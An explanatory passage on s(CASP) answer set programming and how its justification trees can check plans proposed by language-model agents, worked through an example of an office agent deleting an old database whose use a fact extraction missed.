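# Proof trees from s(CASP) as justifications for plans made by language models

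## What are answer set programs, plans and justifications?

In answer set programming (ASP), people write knowledge as logical rules, which can have exceptions, and a general-purpose solver works out what follows from them. ASP took shape in the late 1990s, and researchers have since applied it to robot planning, fault diagnosis, medical guidelines and law. Most ASP solvers compute complete solutions to a whole program. s(CASP), which Arias, Carro and colleagues introduced in *Constraint Answer Set Programming without Grounding* (2018), instead starts from a single question and works backwards through the rules that could support an answer. When it finds an answer, it can return a justification tree, which records the proof with the question at the root and its supports below.

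A newer use of such trees is to justify plans made by language models that act as agents, sending commands to a computer instead of only producing text. An agent has to choose a sequence of actions, and the sequence may break a rule or fail halfway. One remedy is to write the rules for permitted actions as an answer set program. s(CASP) then checks the model's plan against these rules and produces the tree that serves as its justification.

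This section uses a small example in which an office agent must free disk space. The company keeps an old database, `db_old`, and a newer one, `db_new`. Its two services, billing and reports, may read from either. The agent proposes to copy `db_old` to an archive and then delete the original.

### Facts, rules and queries

A fact is a statement that the program takes as given:

```
service(billing).
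```

The word before the bracket is a predicate, and `billing` is a constant, the name of one particular thing. A rule derives new statements from others:

```
in_use(D) :- service(S), reads(S, D).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", the comma means "and", and capital letters are variables. A database D is therefore in use if some service S reads it. The part before the sign is called the head, and the part after it is called the body. A rule without a head forbids its body. For example, `:- keep(D), discard(D).` rules out every solution in which the company both keeps and discards the same database.

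A query puts a question to the program:

```
?- in_use(db_new).
```

s(CASP) looks for a rule whose head matches the query, finds the one above, and then tries to satisfy its body. If the program holds the facts `service(reports)` and `reads(reports, db_new)`, it succeeds with S = reports. The query `?- in_use(D).` leaves the database open, and the answer then includes a value for D.

### Stable models

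Rules with exceptions can depend on one another in circles, so ASP needs an exact definition of a solution. It uses the stable model, proposed by Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz in 1988, which is a set of statements that the program's rules fully support and that contradicts none of them. *Computing Stable Models of Normal Logic Programs Without Grounding* (Marple, Salazar and Gupta, 2017) describes a test for stable models. The test starts with a candidate set M of statements. It deletes every rule whose body contains `not L` for some L in M, and removes the remaining `not` conditions from the other rules. It then derives everything that follows from the facts and rules that are left. M is a stable model if the result is exactly M.

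Two rules that block each other show the test at work:

```
keep(db_old) :- not discard(db_old).
discard(db_old) :- not keep(db_old).
```

If M contains only `keep(db_old)`, the second rule is deleted, and the first loses its condition and becomes a fact. The remaining program yields only `keep(db_old)`, which matches M, so M is a stable model. By symmetry, so is the set that contains only `discard(db_old)`. The empty set is not a stable model, because both rules then remain and yield both statements. The set of both statements is not one either, because neither rule remains to yield them. The program therefore has two stable models. The single rule `r :- not r.` has none. If M is empty, the rule yields r, and if M contains r, the rule is deleted and nothing yields r.

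s(CASP) does not return a whole stable model. It returns a partial stable model, the part that one query needs. For `?- in_use(db_new).` that part contains the reports service and what it reads, and leaves out billing. Where a program has several stable models, one is enough for an answer. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, use the standard terms for this: a statement is credulously true if it holds in some stable model and skeptically true if it holds in all of them. s(CASP) answers are of the credulous sort, so `?- keep(db_old).` and `?- discard(db_old).` both succeed on the two-rule program, each with its own partial model.

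### Two ways of saying "not"

The condition for deleting a database uses default negation:

```
may_delete(D) :- archived(D), not in_use(D).
```

The condition `not in_use(db_old)` holds when the program gives no support for `in_use(db_old)`, whatever the reason for the gap. Classical negation, which a hyphen marks, is stricter. `-in_use(db_old)` holds only if the program supports its falsity, for instance through a rule about databases that administrators have closed to all services:

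```
-in_use(D) :- access_closed(D).
```

*Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1991) added classical negation to logic programs because programs without it could not deal directly with incomplete information. s(CASP) supports both classical negation and negation as failure, and automatically forbids any model in which a statement and its classical negation both hold.

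The usual example is a bus at a railway crossing. Under the rule `cross :- not train.` the bus may cross if there is no evidence of a train. *A Parameterised Hierarchy of Argumentation Semantics for Extended Logic Programming* calls this a dangerous statement because the condition also holds when nothing is known about trains. Under `cross :- -train.` the bus needs positive evidence that no train is coming. In *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, Arias, Carro and colleagues (2021) suppose that track sensors provide this evidence. If the sensors break and send no signal, the bus may still cross under the first rule but not under the second.

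Treating absence as falsity is often perfectly sensible, all the same. A timetable lists the 9:10 train from Stony Brook to New York and has no entry saying that nothing leaves at 9:11, and passengers draw the right conclusion, as Fodor, in *Logic Programming Negation*, points out to his students. Raymond Reiter named the underlying principle the closed-world assumption, according to *Uncertainty and Incompleteness* (2013): whatever the program neither states nor can derive counts as false. A programmer can write the assumption out for one predicate at a time, as Marple and colleagues do in an example about which birds can fly. For the office it would be

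```
-reads(S, D) :- service(S), database(D), not reads(S, D).
```

This line turns every missing `reads` fact into a definite statement that the service does not read the database. The deletion rule above depends on the same assumption even without this line, because `not in_use(D)` can hold just because a `reads` fact is missing. *Philosophy, Computing, and Artificial Intelligence* quotes the logician Robert Kowalski, who says such reasoning is justified when we believe that "we have all the positive information that there is to be had". A railway company can vouch that its timetable is complete, but it is much less clear that anyone can do so for a list of facts that software collected from office documents.

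The ASP reading of `not` is one of several, so a language model and a solver working on the same rules may interpret it differently. *PrologMCP* (2026) describes a tool that connects language-model agents to the programming language Prolog. One of its prompts instructs the model to check "not X" inside a rule against the initially stated facts alone, even if other rules would derive X. In the office example, `not in_use(db_new)` fails under stable models but would hold under this convention, because `in_use` is never a stated fact and only follows from a rule.

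Bao and colleagues tested whether models can follow a reading named in the prompt. They generated 120 small programs and used solvers to certify the correct answer under each of four readings. Three quarters of the programs had loops on which the readings disagree. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every item correctly. Three open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, scored between 31% and 74% depending on the model and the reading. A strong model can evidently follow the ASP convention, but it has to be told which convention applies.

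### Justification trees

In *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2020), Arias, Carro and colleagues define the justification tree as the ordered list of statements in the successful proof of a query, together with the proof that the program's global constraints hold. For `?- in_use(db_new).` the part that concerns the query is short:

```
in_use(db_new) :-
    service(reports),
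    reads(reports, db_new).
```

The two indented lines are leaves, end points that need no further support. Both are facts here. A leaf can also be a numerical constraint that holds, an assumption, or the absence of a fact. To prove that a fact is absent, s(CASP) generates extra rules called dual rules.

s(CASP) can print the tree in English, with "because" in place of `:-` and "there is no evidence that" in place of `not`. One of the test programs encodes about 80 pages of guidance on treating chronic heart failure. Its justification for prescribing ACE inhibitors to a patient cites a measurement of heart function, and also a line to the effect that there is no evidence of a history of angioedema, a dangerous swelling. Arias and colleagues want such lines in the tree because a doctor may wish to double-check them. The wording is exact: the program contains no record of angioedema, and the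 patient may or may not have had it.

### Plans, and what an agent does when it proposes one

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from an initial state to one in which a goal holds. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are true afterwards. Everything an action does not affect stays the same. A sequence is valid if each action's preconditions hold in the state that the previous actions produced and the goal holds at the end.

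Son, Pontelli and colleagues (2022), in *Answer Set Planning*, use the example of a suitcase that unlocks when both its latches are up. The first latch is already up and the second is down. Opening a latch has one precondition, holding the right key, and one effect, that the latch is up. Someone who holds only the second key has a valid plan of one step, opening the second latch. Someone who holds only the first key could not take that step and would have to fetch the second key first.

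In answer set planning, the subject of that survey, the programmer encodes the problem so that each stable model corresponds to a solution, and the solver finds the plan. In a language-model agent, the language model generates the list of actions as text, other software executes it, and a solver, if used at all, only checks it. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) measured how good such lists have become. Each language model received a formal description of the actions, the initial state and the goal, plus two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes, and had to return a complete plan without tools. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 tasks, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner in the comparison, while GPT-3.5 had solved none.

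Conventional planners return only valid plans, but language models can return invalid ones even at this level of skill, so Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through a validator and discarded the failures. Their models were also given a complete and correct initial state. For an office agent, the facts for the check have to come from its instructions, documents and tool outputs, and often a language model extracts them too. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (Tudor, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes chatbots in which a language model translates a user's sentences into predicates and s(CASP) reasons over the result.

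### Two meanings of "grounding"

The literature on ASP and the literature on AI systems in general both use the word "grounding", for unrelated things.

In ASP, grounding (more clearly called "instantiation") means replacing a program's variables with constants so that the solver can process it (Kaminski and Schaub, 2021, *On the Foundations of Grounding in Answer Set Programming*). The rule for `in_use` has two variables. With four constants in the program (two databases and two services), naive replacement produces sixteen copies of the rule, most of them useless, such as one in which a database reads a service. Modern systems remove many useless copies, but large programs can still become far larger when grounded, and a variable that ranges over all the moments between noon and one o'clock has infinitely many values to substitute. s(CASP) skips grounding and keeps the variables during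 reasoning. Given only the fact `p(a)`, it can answer the query `?- not p(X).` with "any X other than a".

The other meaning of "grounding" goes back to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) how symbols that a machine manipulates purely by their shape could be about anything. He compared the difficulty to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. For a program like the office one, the practical question is whether `reads(reports, db_new)` matches what the reports service does. "Fact grounding" here means that tie between a symbol and the state of the world.

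A solver contributes nothing to fact grounding. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in their planning tasks with random strings, the conventional planners performed exactly as before, because they do not use the meanings of names. A well-chosen name does not help either when a neural network decides whether the symbol applies. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving system trained to stop if its camera shows a red light or a pedestrian. The network may learn to switch on `red_light` for pedestrians as well, in which case the car still stops correctly but its stated reason is wrong. The phrase "without grounding" in descriptions of s(CASP) therefore refers only to instantiation, not to whether the facts in a program are true.

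### The database example

The office agent's program consists of four facts and two rules:

```
database(db_old).
service(billing).
service(reports).
reads(reports, db_new).

in_use(D) :- service(S), reads(S, D).
may_delete(D) :- archived(D), not in_use(D).
```

The agent can take two kinds of action:

| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `copy(D)` | `database(D)` | `archived(D)` |
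| `delete(D)` | `archived(D)` and `not in_use(D)` | D no longer takes up disk space |

Its proposed plan is `[copy(db_old), delete(db_old)]`. The order matters, because the archive holds no copy of `db_old` until the first action has run.

A language model extracted the four facts from the company's internal documents, and all four are true. In reality, however, the billing service also reads the old database. The extraction missed this, so the program lacks the line

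```
reads(billing, db_old).
```

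## How does s(CASP) build a justification tree?

s(CASP) proved `in_use(db_new)` from one rule and two facts. The office agent's deletion depends on a condition of the opposite kind, `not in_use(db_old)`, and no rule in the program has `not in_use` as its head. s(CASP) therefore generates the missing rules, the dual rules, before it runs a query. It also generates a consistency check and appends it to every query. An interpreter then tries to prove both, and the tree records the steps that succeeded.

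### From Galliwasp to s(CASP)

According to Marple and colleagues, researchers long thought it impossible to compute stable models by working backwards from a query, even for programs without variables. Galliwasp, a system from the University of Texas at Dallas, did this, but only for programs without variables. Marple and Gupta (2014), in *Dynamic Consistency Checking in Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming*, still left programs with variables to future work. Their next system, s(ASP), handled them in 2017.

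A year later, Arias and colleagues rewrote s(ASP) as s(CASP) and connected it to constraint solvers, so programs can reason about quantities such as times and measurements. On four test problems, s(CASP) was five to ten times as fast as s(ASP). A later version for SWI-Prolog, a free Prolog system, is often about ten times faster than the original s(CASP), partly because it keeps an index of loops and proved statements.

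### Dual rules

s(CASP) derives dual rules in two steps, which the predicate `service` illustrates. The program has two facts about it, `service(billing)` and `service(reports)`. These facts name two services but do not rule out others. Clark's completion, which Keith Clark described in 1978, closes this gap by turning "if" into "if and only if":

```
service(S)  <->  S = billing  or  S = reports
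```

s(CASP) then negates both sides. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A or B)" means "not A and not B", so the result is

```
not service(S) :- S \= billing, S \= reports.
```

The sign `\=` means "differs from". (In the real output, each of the two conditions gets a small rule of its own.)

The rule for `in_use` takes more work, because its body mentions a service S that does not appear in its head. A database is in use if at least one such S exists, so it is not in use if every S fails:

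```
in_use(D)      <->  for some S:   service(S) and reads(S, D)
not in_use(D)  <->  for every S:  not service(S) or not reads(S, D)
```

Written as rules, the second line becomes

```
not in_use(D) :- forall(S, not o_in_use_1(D, S)).
not o_in_use_1(D, S) :- not service(S).
not o_in_use_1(D, S) :- service(S), not reads(S, D).
```

Here `o_in_use_1` is an auxiliary predicate that stands for the body of the original rule. The program's single `reads` fact, `reads(reports, db_new)`, also has a dual:

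```
not reads(S, D) :- S \= reports.
not reads(S, D) :- S = reports, D \= db_new.
```

The conditions `service(S)` in the last rule for `o_in_use_1` and `S = reports` in the last rule for `reads` keep s(CASP) from finding the same case twice. The rules would be correct without them. As a side effect, a tree usually gives only one reason for a negation even when several exist. In their 2020 paper on justifications, Arias and colleagues use a program about eye treatment in which laser surgery is wrong for a patient named Peter both because he is short of money and because he is due to get a corrective lens. The tree includes only the first reason.

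### How a negated query returns values

Prolog's usual negation tries to prove a statement and reports the opposite result, so it succeeds or fails but never supplies a value for a variable. s(CASP) instead treats `not p(X)` like any other goal, meaning a statement it still has to prove. It works through the dual rules, and the conditions it collects become part of the answer. *A Short Tutorial on s(CASP)* (Arias, Gupta and Carro, 2021) gives two examples. If the only rule is `p(X) :- X > 0`, the answer to `?- not p(X).` is X ≤ 0. Similarly, a query for a B that is not in the list of numbers from 1 to 5 returns any B that differs from all five.

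For the office program, `?- not in_use(D).` returns `D \= db_new`. This answer covers `db_old`, but also `billing`, which is not a database, and every name the program never mentions. Marple and colleagues designed s(ASP) to assume that infinitely many things exist beyond those the program names. Given the fact `d(1)` and the rule `p(X) :- not d(X)`, a solver that replaces X with the program's only constant finds nothing that satisfies p, while s(ASP) finds that everything other than 1 does. Each answer is correct for the universe that its solver assumes. To get only databases, a user has to query `?- database(D), not in_use(D).`, which returns `D = db_old`.

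### The forall test

The dual of `in_use` contains a `forall`, which succeeds only if its inner goal holds for every value of a variable. s(CASP) cannot try infinitely many values one by one. It runs the inner goal once with the variable free and looks at what happened to the variable:

- If the variable is still free, the goal holds for everything, and `forall` succeeds.
- If the variable now has one particular value, that answer covers too little, and s(CASP) backtracks to look for another.
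- If the variable may be anything except certain values, s(CASP) runs the goal again for each of those values. All of these runs have to succeed.

For `not in_use(db_old)`, the inner goal is `not o_in_use_1(db_old, S)`. The rule with `not service(S)` succeeds for every S except `billing` and `reports`, which leaves two values to test. For `billing`, s(CASP) proves `not reads(billing, db_old)` because the only `reads` fact is about the reports service. For `reports`, it proves `not reads(reports, db_old)` because that fact names `db_new`, not `db_old`. The `forall` therefore holds, and so does `not in_use(db_old)`.

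s(CASP) assumes an infinite universe, so if the program contains only the fact `p(1)`, then `forall(X, p(X))` fails. That result would be wrong if 1 were the only thing in the universe.

Numerical constraints need a more general test, because a list of excluded values cannot describe a range. The version in the 2018 paper by Arias and colleagues tracks the part of the domain that no answer has covered yet. If the first answer is 0 ≤ X ≤ 5, s(CASP) runs the goal again for X < 0 and for X > 5. `forall` succeeds if answers cover both ranges and fails if any gap remains. The method can finish even when the goal has infinitely many answers, if finitely many of them cover the domain.

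Evaluating `forall` is also one of the most computationally demanding steps in s(CASP), according to Jurjo-Rivas, Gupta and colleagues (2026) in *An Approach to the Abstract Interpretation of Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming*. An answer with n constraints can leave up to 2^n − 1 combinations to examine. The existing implementation cuts this to n by assuming that all the variables under a `forall` constrain one another, but it still needed 263 seconds on a benchmark about water flowing from a tap. Jurjo-Rivas and colleagues analysed the program in advance to find out which variables can affect each other, and the time fell to one second. The existing implementation's assumption also produced a wrong result on a benchmark about a light, which their version answered. An error in the code that evaluates `forall` can therefore make a justification tree unreliable.

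### What happens to each goal

While it runs, s(CASP) keeps two records. The call path lists the goals that lead from the query to the current goal and that are still open. The other record is the set of goals that s(CASP) has already proved. In the procedure that Marple and colleagues devised for s(ASP), on which s(CASP) builds, each new goal goes through these steps:

1. If the set of proved goals contains the negation of the goal, the goal fails.
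2. If the set contains the goal itself, the goal succeeds without a second proof.
3. If the negation of the goal only overlaps with a proved goal, the interpreter restricts the variables until the overlap is gone. After a proof of `pi(3.14)`, for instance, `not pi(X)` can still succeed, but only with `X \= 3.14`.
4. If the goal matches one on the call path, the interpreter has found a loop and applies the loop rules below.
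5. Otherwise the interpreter picks a rule whose head matches the goal and proves the conditions in its body from left to right. If it succeeds, the goal joins the set.

When a condition fails, the interpreter backtracks to its latest choice and tries the next option. The tree marks a reused goal as `proved`, or "justified above" in the English version, and does not repeat its supports. At the end, the set of proved goals is the partial stable model that s(CASP) returns with the tree.

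### Three kinds of loop

When rules lead back to the goal they started from, s(CASP)'s next step depends on how many negations lie between the two occurrences of the goal.

With no negations, the loop is positive, and the goal fails. Suppose billing runs only if reports runs, and reports runs only if billing runs:

```
runs(billing) :- runs(reports).
runs(reports) :- runs(billing).
```

The query `?- runs(billing).` leads to `runs(reports)` and back to `runs(billing)`. The two statements would support only each other, so no stable model contains either, and the query correctly fails. s(CASP) fails a repeated goal in this way only if it is equal to the earlier one, because a looser match would cut off legitimate recursion. For example, a program can define the natural numbers by stating that 0 is one and that adding 1 to any natural number gives another. Arias and colleagues point out that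 with a looser match, this program would produce 0 and then stop.

A loop with an odd number of negations also leads to failure. In the program `r :- not r.` from the previous section, a proof of r requires `not r`, so success would put both r and `not r` in the same model. The loop can be longer, as in `p :- q.`, `q :- not r.` and `r :- p.`, where p depends on its own negation through q and r.

When a goal recurs in its own proof with an even number of negations, two or more, between the occurrences, s(CASP) lets it succeed as an assumption. The two rules about keeping or discarding `db_old` form such a loop. To prove `keep(db_old)`, s(CASP) needs `not discard(db_old)`, whose dual rule requires `keep(db_old)`. There are two negations between the occurrences, so s(CASP) assumes that the company keeps the database and marks the assumption in the tree. The query `?- discard(db_old).` succeeds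 in the same way. The rules leave the choice open, and neither answer rests on a fact about the database.

Some recursion never returns to an earlier goal. If proving `s(1)` requires proving `s(2)`, which requires proving `s(3)`, and so on, each goal is new, and the interpreter runs forever unless the programmer adds a stopping point.

### The consistency check

A rule unrelated to the query can leave a program without any stable model, so proving the query is not enough. For example, adding `r :- not r.` to the rules about `db_old` leaves the program with no stable model, so no query should succeed. But the proof of `keep(db_old)` doesn't involve `r`, so the loop rules alone would accept it.

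The s(CASP) compiler therefore looks for such rules in advance. It draws a graph with a link from the head of each rule to every condition in its body, and counts the negations around each cycle. A rule on an odd cycle, such as `p :- q, not p.`, restricts every stable model: either q does not hold, or another rule supports p. The compiler turns this into a small check:

```
chk_1 :- not q.
chk_1 :- q, p.
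```

The compiler also creates checks for rules without a head, such as `:- keep(D), discard(D).`, and for any statement that could hold together with its classical negation. Because these restrictions apply to all values of their variables, each check with variables uses `forall`. The compiler gathers the checks into one goal, `nmr_check` (for "non-monotonic reasoning check"), and runs it after every query. Marple and colleagues proved that this procedure is sound for the programs that s(ASP) accepts.

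The check can take a lot of computation. Marple and Gupta count 25,100 checks for placing 20 queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. s(CASP) also normally completes a candidate model before testing it, which can waste work. In a search for a round trip through a set of towns, it may pick two roads into the same town early on and still work out the rest of the route. Arias, Carro and Gupta (2021), in *Towards Dynamic Consistency Checking in Goal-directed Predicate Answer Set Programming*, tested each statement when it was about to enter the model, and some programs ran up to 90 times faster. Jurjo-Rivas and colleagues remove checks that can never matter. For example, `p(X) :- q(X, Y), not p(Y).` looks like an odd loop, but if the only fact about q is `q(a, b)`, the rule never leads back to the same goal.

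Users can also switch the check off for debugging. With the check off, s(CASP) returns a partial model for a query to the program with `r :- not r.`, even though the program has no stable model. Anyone relying on a tree should therefore confirm that it includes the line for the global constraints.

### The opera example

Arias and colleagues illustrate the whole procedure with a program about a man named Bob. On any day he either goes to the opera or stays home, and on Monday he stays home:

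```
opera(D) :- not home(D).
home(D) :- not opera(D).
home(monday).
```

The query `?- opera(D).` asks on which days Bob can go to the opera. To prove `opera(D)`, s(CASP) needs `not home(D)`. The program has two ways of proving `home`, and the dual has to block both:

```
not home(D) :- not o_home_1(D), not o_home_2(D).
not o_home_1(D) :- opera(D).
not o_home_2(D) :- D \= monday.
```

The goal `not o_home_1(D)` blocks the rule that Bob is home when he is not at the opera. Its dual requires `opera(D)`, which is the query itself. The path from the query back to itself passes through two negations, so this is an even loop, and `opera(D)` succeeds as an assumption. The goal `not o_home_2(D)` blocks the fact about Monday. It succeeds by adding the constraint `D \= monday`, which then applies to D everywhere in the proof. The answer is any day other than Monday, and the tree is

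```
opera(D) :-
    not home(D) :-
        not o_home_1(D) :-
            chs(opera(D)).
        not o_home_2(D) :-
            D \= monday.
global_constraint.
```

s(CASP) prints the constraint on D next to every line, and it is omitted here for readability. The leaf `chs(opera(D))` marks the assumption, and the English version of the tree introduces it with "it is assumed that". (The letters stand for "coinductive hypothesis set", the technical name for the set of proved goals.) The last line records that the global constraints hold, which is trivial here because there are none. The two leaves carry different weight. The exclusion of Monday follows from a fact, but nothing in the program shows that Bob goes to the opera on any other day. It only allows him to.

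Now suppose that Bob's best friend visits on Tuesday with her baby, and that taking a baby to the opera is a bad idea:

```
:- baby(D), opera(D).
baby(tuesday).
```

The compiler turns the rule without a head into a check that for every D, either there is no baby or Bob is not at the opera:

```
not o_chk_1 :- forall(D, not o_chk_1(D)).
not o_chk_1(D) :- not baby(D).
not o_chk_1(D) :- baby(D), not opera(D).
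```

After s(CASP) proves the query, it runs this check. With D free, `not baby(D)` succeeds for every day except Tuesday, which leaves only Tuesday to test. The baby is there on Tuesday, so s(CASP) must prove `not opera(tuesday)`. The dual rule requires `home(tuesday)`, and the rule for `home` leads back to `not opera(tuesday)`. This is another even loop, so s(CASP) assumes that Bob does not go to the opera on Tuesday.

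The set of proved goals, however, already contains `opera(D)` for every day other than Monday. To avoid a contradiction, s(CASP) narrows D again, and the final answer is `D \= monday, D \= tuesday`. The part of the tree that covers the check now has content. Without the auxiliary lines, and with B standing for any day other than Tuesday, it reads

```
global_constraint :-
    not baby(B),
    baby(tuesday),
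    not opera(tuesday) :-
        home(tuesday) :-
            chs(not opera(tuesday)).
```

The answer to the query thus shows that Tuesday is excluded, but the reason appears only under the global constraints, so a reader who skips that part does not learn why.

### From tree to English

s(CASP) translates the tree line by line with fixed patterns. Programmers can replace a pattern with a template, which begins with `#pred`. One template for the opera program is `#pred opera(D) :: 'Bob goes to the opera on @(D:day)'.` The mark `@(D:day)` shows where the value of D belongs and what kind of thing it is. If D has the value Monday, s(CASP) prints "the day monday", and if D only has to differ from Monday, it prints "a day D not equal monday". Arias and colleagues also supply a template for the negated statement, `not home(D)`. For the version without the baby, the two kinds of output compare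 as follows:

| Line of the tree | Fixed pattern | With templates |
|---|---|---|
| `opera(D)` | 'opera' holds (for D), with D not equal monday | Bob goes to the opera on a day D not equal monday |
| `not home(D)` | there is no evidence that 'home' holds (for D), with D not equal monday | Bob does not stay at home on D not equal monday |
| `D \= monday` | D is not equal monday | D is not equal monday |

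When several templates fit a statement, s(CASP) uses the one that comes first in the program. A programmer can therefore write special wording for one case and general wording for the rest. In the heart-failure program, the template for pregnancy also mentions patients who are planning to get pregnant, while a general template covers most other conditions. The fixed patterns can also describe ranges. Given the rule `p(X) :- X #> 3.`, where `#>` means "greater than" for numbers, the version for SWI-Prolog reports no evidence that p holds "for any number less than or equal to 3".

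Templates make trees easier to read, but they can change how strong a statement sounds. The fixed pattern expresses `not home(D)` as a lack of evidence, while the template turns it into a flat claim that Bob does not stay at home. The proof is the same in both cases, and s(CASP) does not check that a template matches the logic. For the office agent, a template that renders `not in_use(D)` as "no service uses D" would overstate what the proof supports. "The program records no service that uses D" would be accurate.

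The display settings also determine what a reader sees:

| Setting | What the tree shows |
|---|---|
| `short` | only the statements that the programmer has selected with `#show` |
| `mid` | all statements with predicates from the program, including classical negations |
| `neg`, together with `short` or `mid` | the default negations of those predicates as well |
| `long` | everything, including auxiliary predicates, `forall` and built-in operations |

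In the opera tree, `mid` with `neg` removes the lines for `o_home_1` and `o_home_2` but keeps `not home(D)`. Without `neg`, `not home(D)` disappears too. The 2021 tutorial by Arias and colleagues gives `mid` with `neg` as the default, and the `pos` setting leaves out the negations. `pos` would be a poor choice for a rule like the office's `may_delete`, because the tree would show that the agent has archived the database but hide the condition that nothing uses it.

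### The heart-failure program

In 2020 Arias and colleagues used the heart-failure program from the previous section to test trees at a realistic size. The program keeps the general reasoning patterns, the treatment guide and the patient's record in separate files. The query `?- chose(ace_inhibitors).` checks whether the patient should get ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug. The tree justifies this choice by the stage of the disease and the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat, measured at 0.35. It also shows that the patient should take diuretics as well, and that two other drug types are excluded because they are incompatible with ACE inhibitors.

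The query took 0.34 seconds without a tree. Producing a tree added 6% to 15% to that time, and a complete tree in English on a web page added the most. The increase is small because the interpreter has to work through the proof anyway, and the tree only records it.

Arias and colleagues ran the same query with xclingo, an explanation tool based on causal justifications. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (2026) surveys this approach along with others. xclingo uses the solver clingo, which computes complete stable models. The query took 1 minute and 53 seconds with xclingo and 0.35 seconds with s(CASP). xclingo's justification listed the recommendation, the diagnosis and the measurement but left out the negated conditions, such as the absence of contraindications. It also did not fully explain why the program discarded the other drugs.

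Most of the time difference comes from the number of models. The program has 1,024 stable models for this query, because treatments unrelated to ACE inhibitors can be in a model or not. xclingo went through all of them at about 0.11 seconds each, so it was faster per model than s(CASP) on its single partial model. The opera program without the baby shows the same effect on a small scale. Restricted to the seven days of the week, it has 2^6 = 64 stable models, since Bob has a free choice on six days. s(CASP) covers all six days with one answer, `D \= monday`.

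The comparison covers one query, and the two systems did different amounts of work. s(CASP) would lose most of its advantage if someone wanted explanations for every possible combination of treatments. It is also slow on problems that require a search through many combinations. When Jurjo-Rivas and colleagues used it to colour a five-node graph with three colours, it took 80 seconds to produce 150 answers, or 65 seconds after they specialised the program in advance. The office agent's case is closer to the treatment query, because the language model supplies the plan and s(CASP) does not have to search for one.

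## What does a finished tree prove, and what does it leave out?

The basic guarantee behind a finished tree is a theorem about s(ASP), the predecessor of s(CASP) without numerical constraints. Marple and colleagues proved that every partial model s(ASP) returns is part of some stable model of the program. The theorem applies to a limited class of programs, and a user checking a plan may want more than membership in one stable model.

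### The soundness theorem

A proof procedure is sound if it never returns a wrong answer, and complete if it finds an answer whenever one exists. To state soundness for s(ASP), let P be a program, M a partial model that s(ASP) returns, and U the universe of things that a variable can stand for. Let P_U and M_U be P and M after members of U have replaced the variables in every permitted way. Then P_U has a stable model X with

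```
L ∈ X   for every statement L in M_U
L ∉ X   for every condition "not L" in M_U
```

In the office example, the query `?- database(D), not in_use(D).` returns `db_old`, and its partial model includes `database(db_old)` and `not in_use(db_old)`. The program's stable model consists of the four facts and `in_use(db_new)`. The stable model contains `database(db_old)` and lacks `in_use(db_old)`, as the theorem requires.

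The universe U contains everything the program can name, plus infinitely many extra constants. Marple and colleagues borrow this construction from the logician Joseph Shoenfield, who proved that the extra constants do not change which of the original formulas hold. A programmer who leaves a variable unrestricted can still get an unexpected result. Arias and colleagues give the example of a program with the fact `married(john)` and the rule `:- not married(X).` Most ASP systems cannot process the rule, because nothing limits X. s(ASP) accepts it and requires everything in U to be married. Only `john` is married, so the program has no stable model.

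The office could make the same mistake with `:- not archived(D).` if it wanted every database to have an archive copy. The rule would demand an archive copy of everything in the universe, and every query would fail. The correct version is `:- database(D), not archived(D).`

### How the proof works

The stable model X usually contains statements that s(ASP) never examined, so the proof has to show that a complete stable model containing the partial one exists.

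Marple and colleagues begin by trimming the program. For each proved statement, they remove the rules that the search did not use, since an extra rule for a statement that is already true changes nothing. For `in_use(db_new)`, for example, they drop the copy of the rule about billing and keep the copy about reports. In the rules for statements that s(ASP) has proved false, they remove the conditions that the search did not check. Each of these rules still has at least one failing condition that blocks it.

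They then divide the trimmed program into a bottom, which contains the rules about statements in the partial model, and a top, which contains all the other rules. No rule in the bottom depends on the top. In 1994, Vladimir Lifschitz and Hudson Turner proved a splitting theorem for programs with this structure. If you simplify the top using a stable model of the bottom, then combining that model with a stable model of the simplified top gives a stable model of the whole program.

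The partial model is a stable model of the bottom, because the search found a derivation for every positive statement and a failing condition in every rule for each negated statement. The top needs a separate argument, since s(ASP) has not solved it. According to Marple and colleagues, only an odd loop could leave the top without a stable model. The consistency check has already confirmed that every rule on such a loop has a failing condition or a head that is true anyway, so the top has a stable model.

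This step of the proof fails if s(CASP) skips part of the check. The version embedded in SWI-Prolog checks only the global constraints that overlap with the rules the query can reach. If a program contains the unrelated rule `r :- not r.`, default s(CASP) fails every query, while the embedded version can still prove `in_use(db_new)`. The resulting tree doesn't show whether the whole program has a stable model. Some users may accept this because people sometimes want answers that do not involve the inconsistent part of a program, as Marple and colleagues note.

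### Legal programs and endless searches

The theorem covers what Marple and colleagues call legal programs. They have to meet these conditions:

- Every variable in an arithmetic operation has a value by the time s(ASP) reaches the operation.
- No answer depends on left recursion, in which a rule's first condition calls the rule's own predicate, as in `linked(X, Z) :- linked(X, Y), link(Y, Z).`
- s(ASP) never has to make two variables differ from each other while neither has a value.

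The last condition can fail in very small programs. Given only the fact `same(A, A)`, s(ASP) stops with an error on the query `?- not same(A, 2), not same(B, 1), not same(A, B).` By the final step, it has recorded that A is not 2 and that B is not 1, but it cannot record that A differs from B. s(CASP) lifts the restriction on arithmetic for linear constraints, but its 2018 version kept the restriction on pairs of variables.

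For finite programs without variables, s(ASP) is both sound and complete, so if a query fails, no stable model satisfies it. No procedure could be complete for all legal programs, because some have stable models that are impossible to compute. Krzysztof Apt and Howard Blair showed in 1990 that this can happen even when a program has no loops through negation and therefore has exactly one stable model. Marple and colleagues left defining the largest class of programs for which s(ASP) is complete to future work.

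The search may also never end. Suppose the office adds the rule that a database is safe if its backup is safe, and no fact says that anything is safe:

```
safe(D) :- safe(backup(D)).
```

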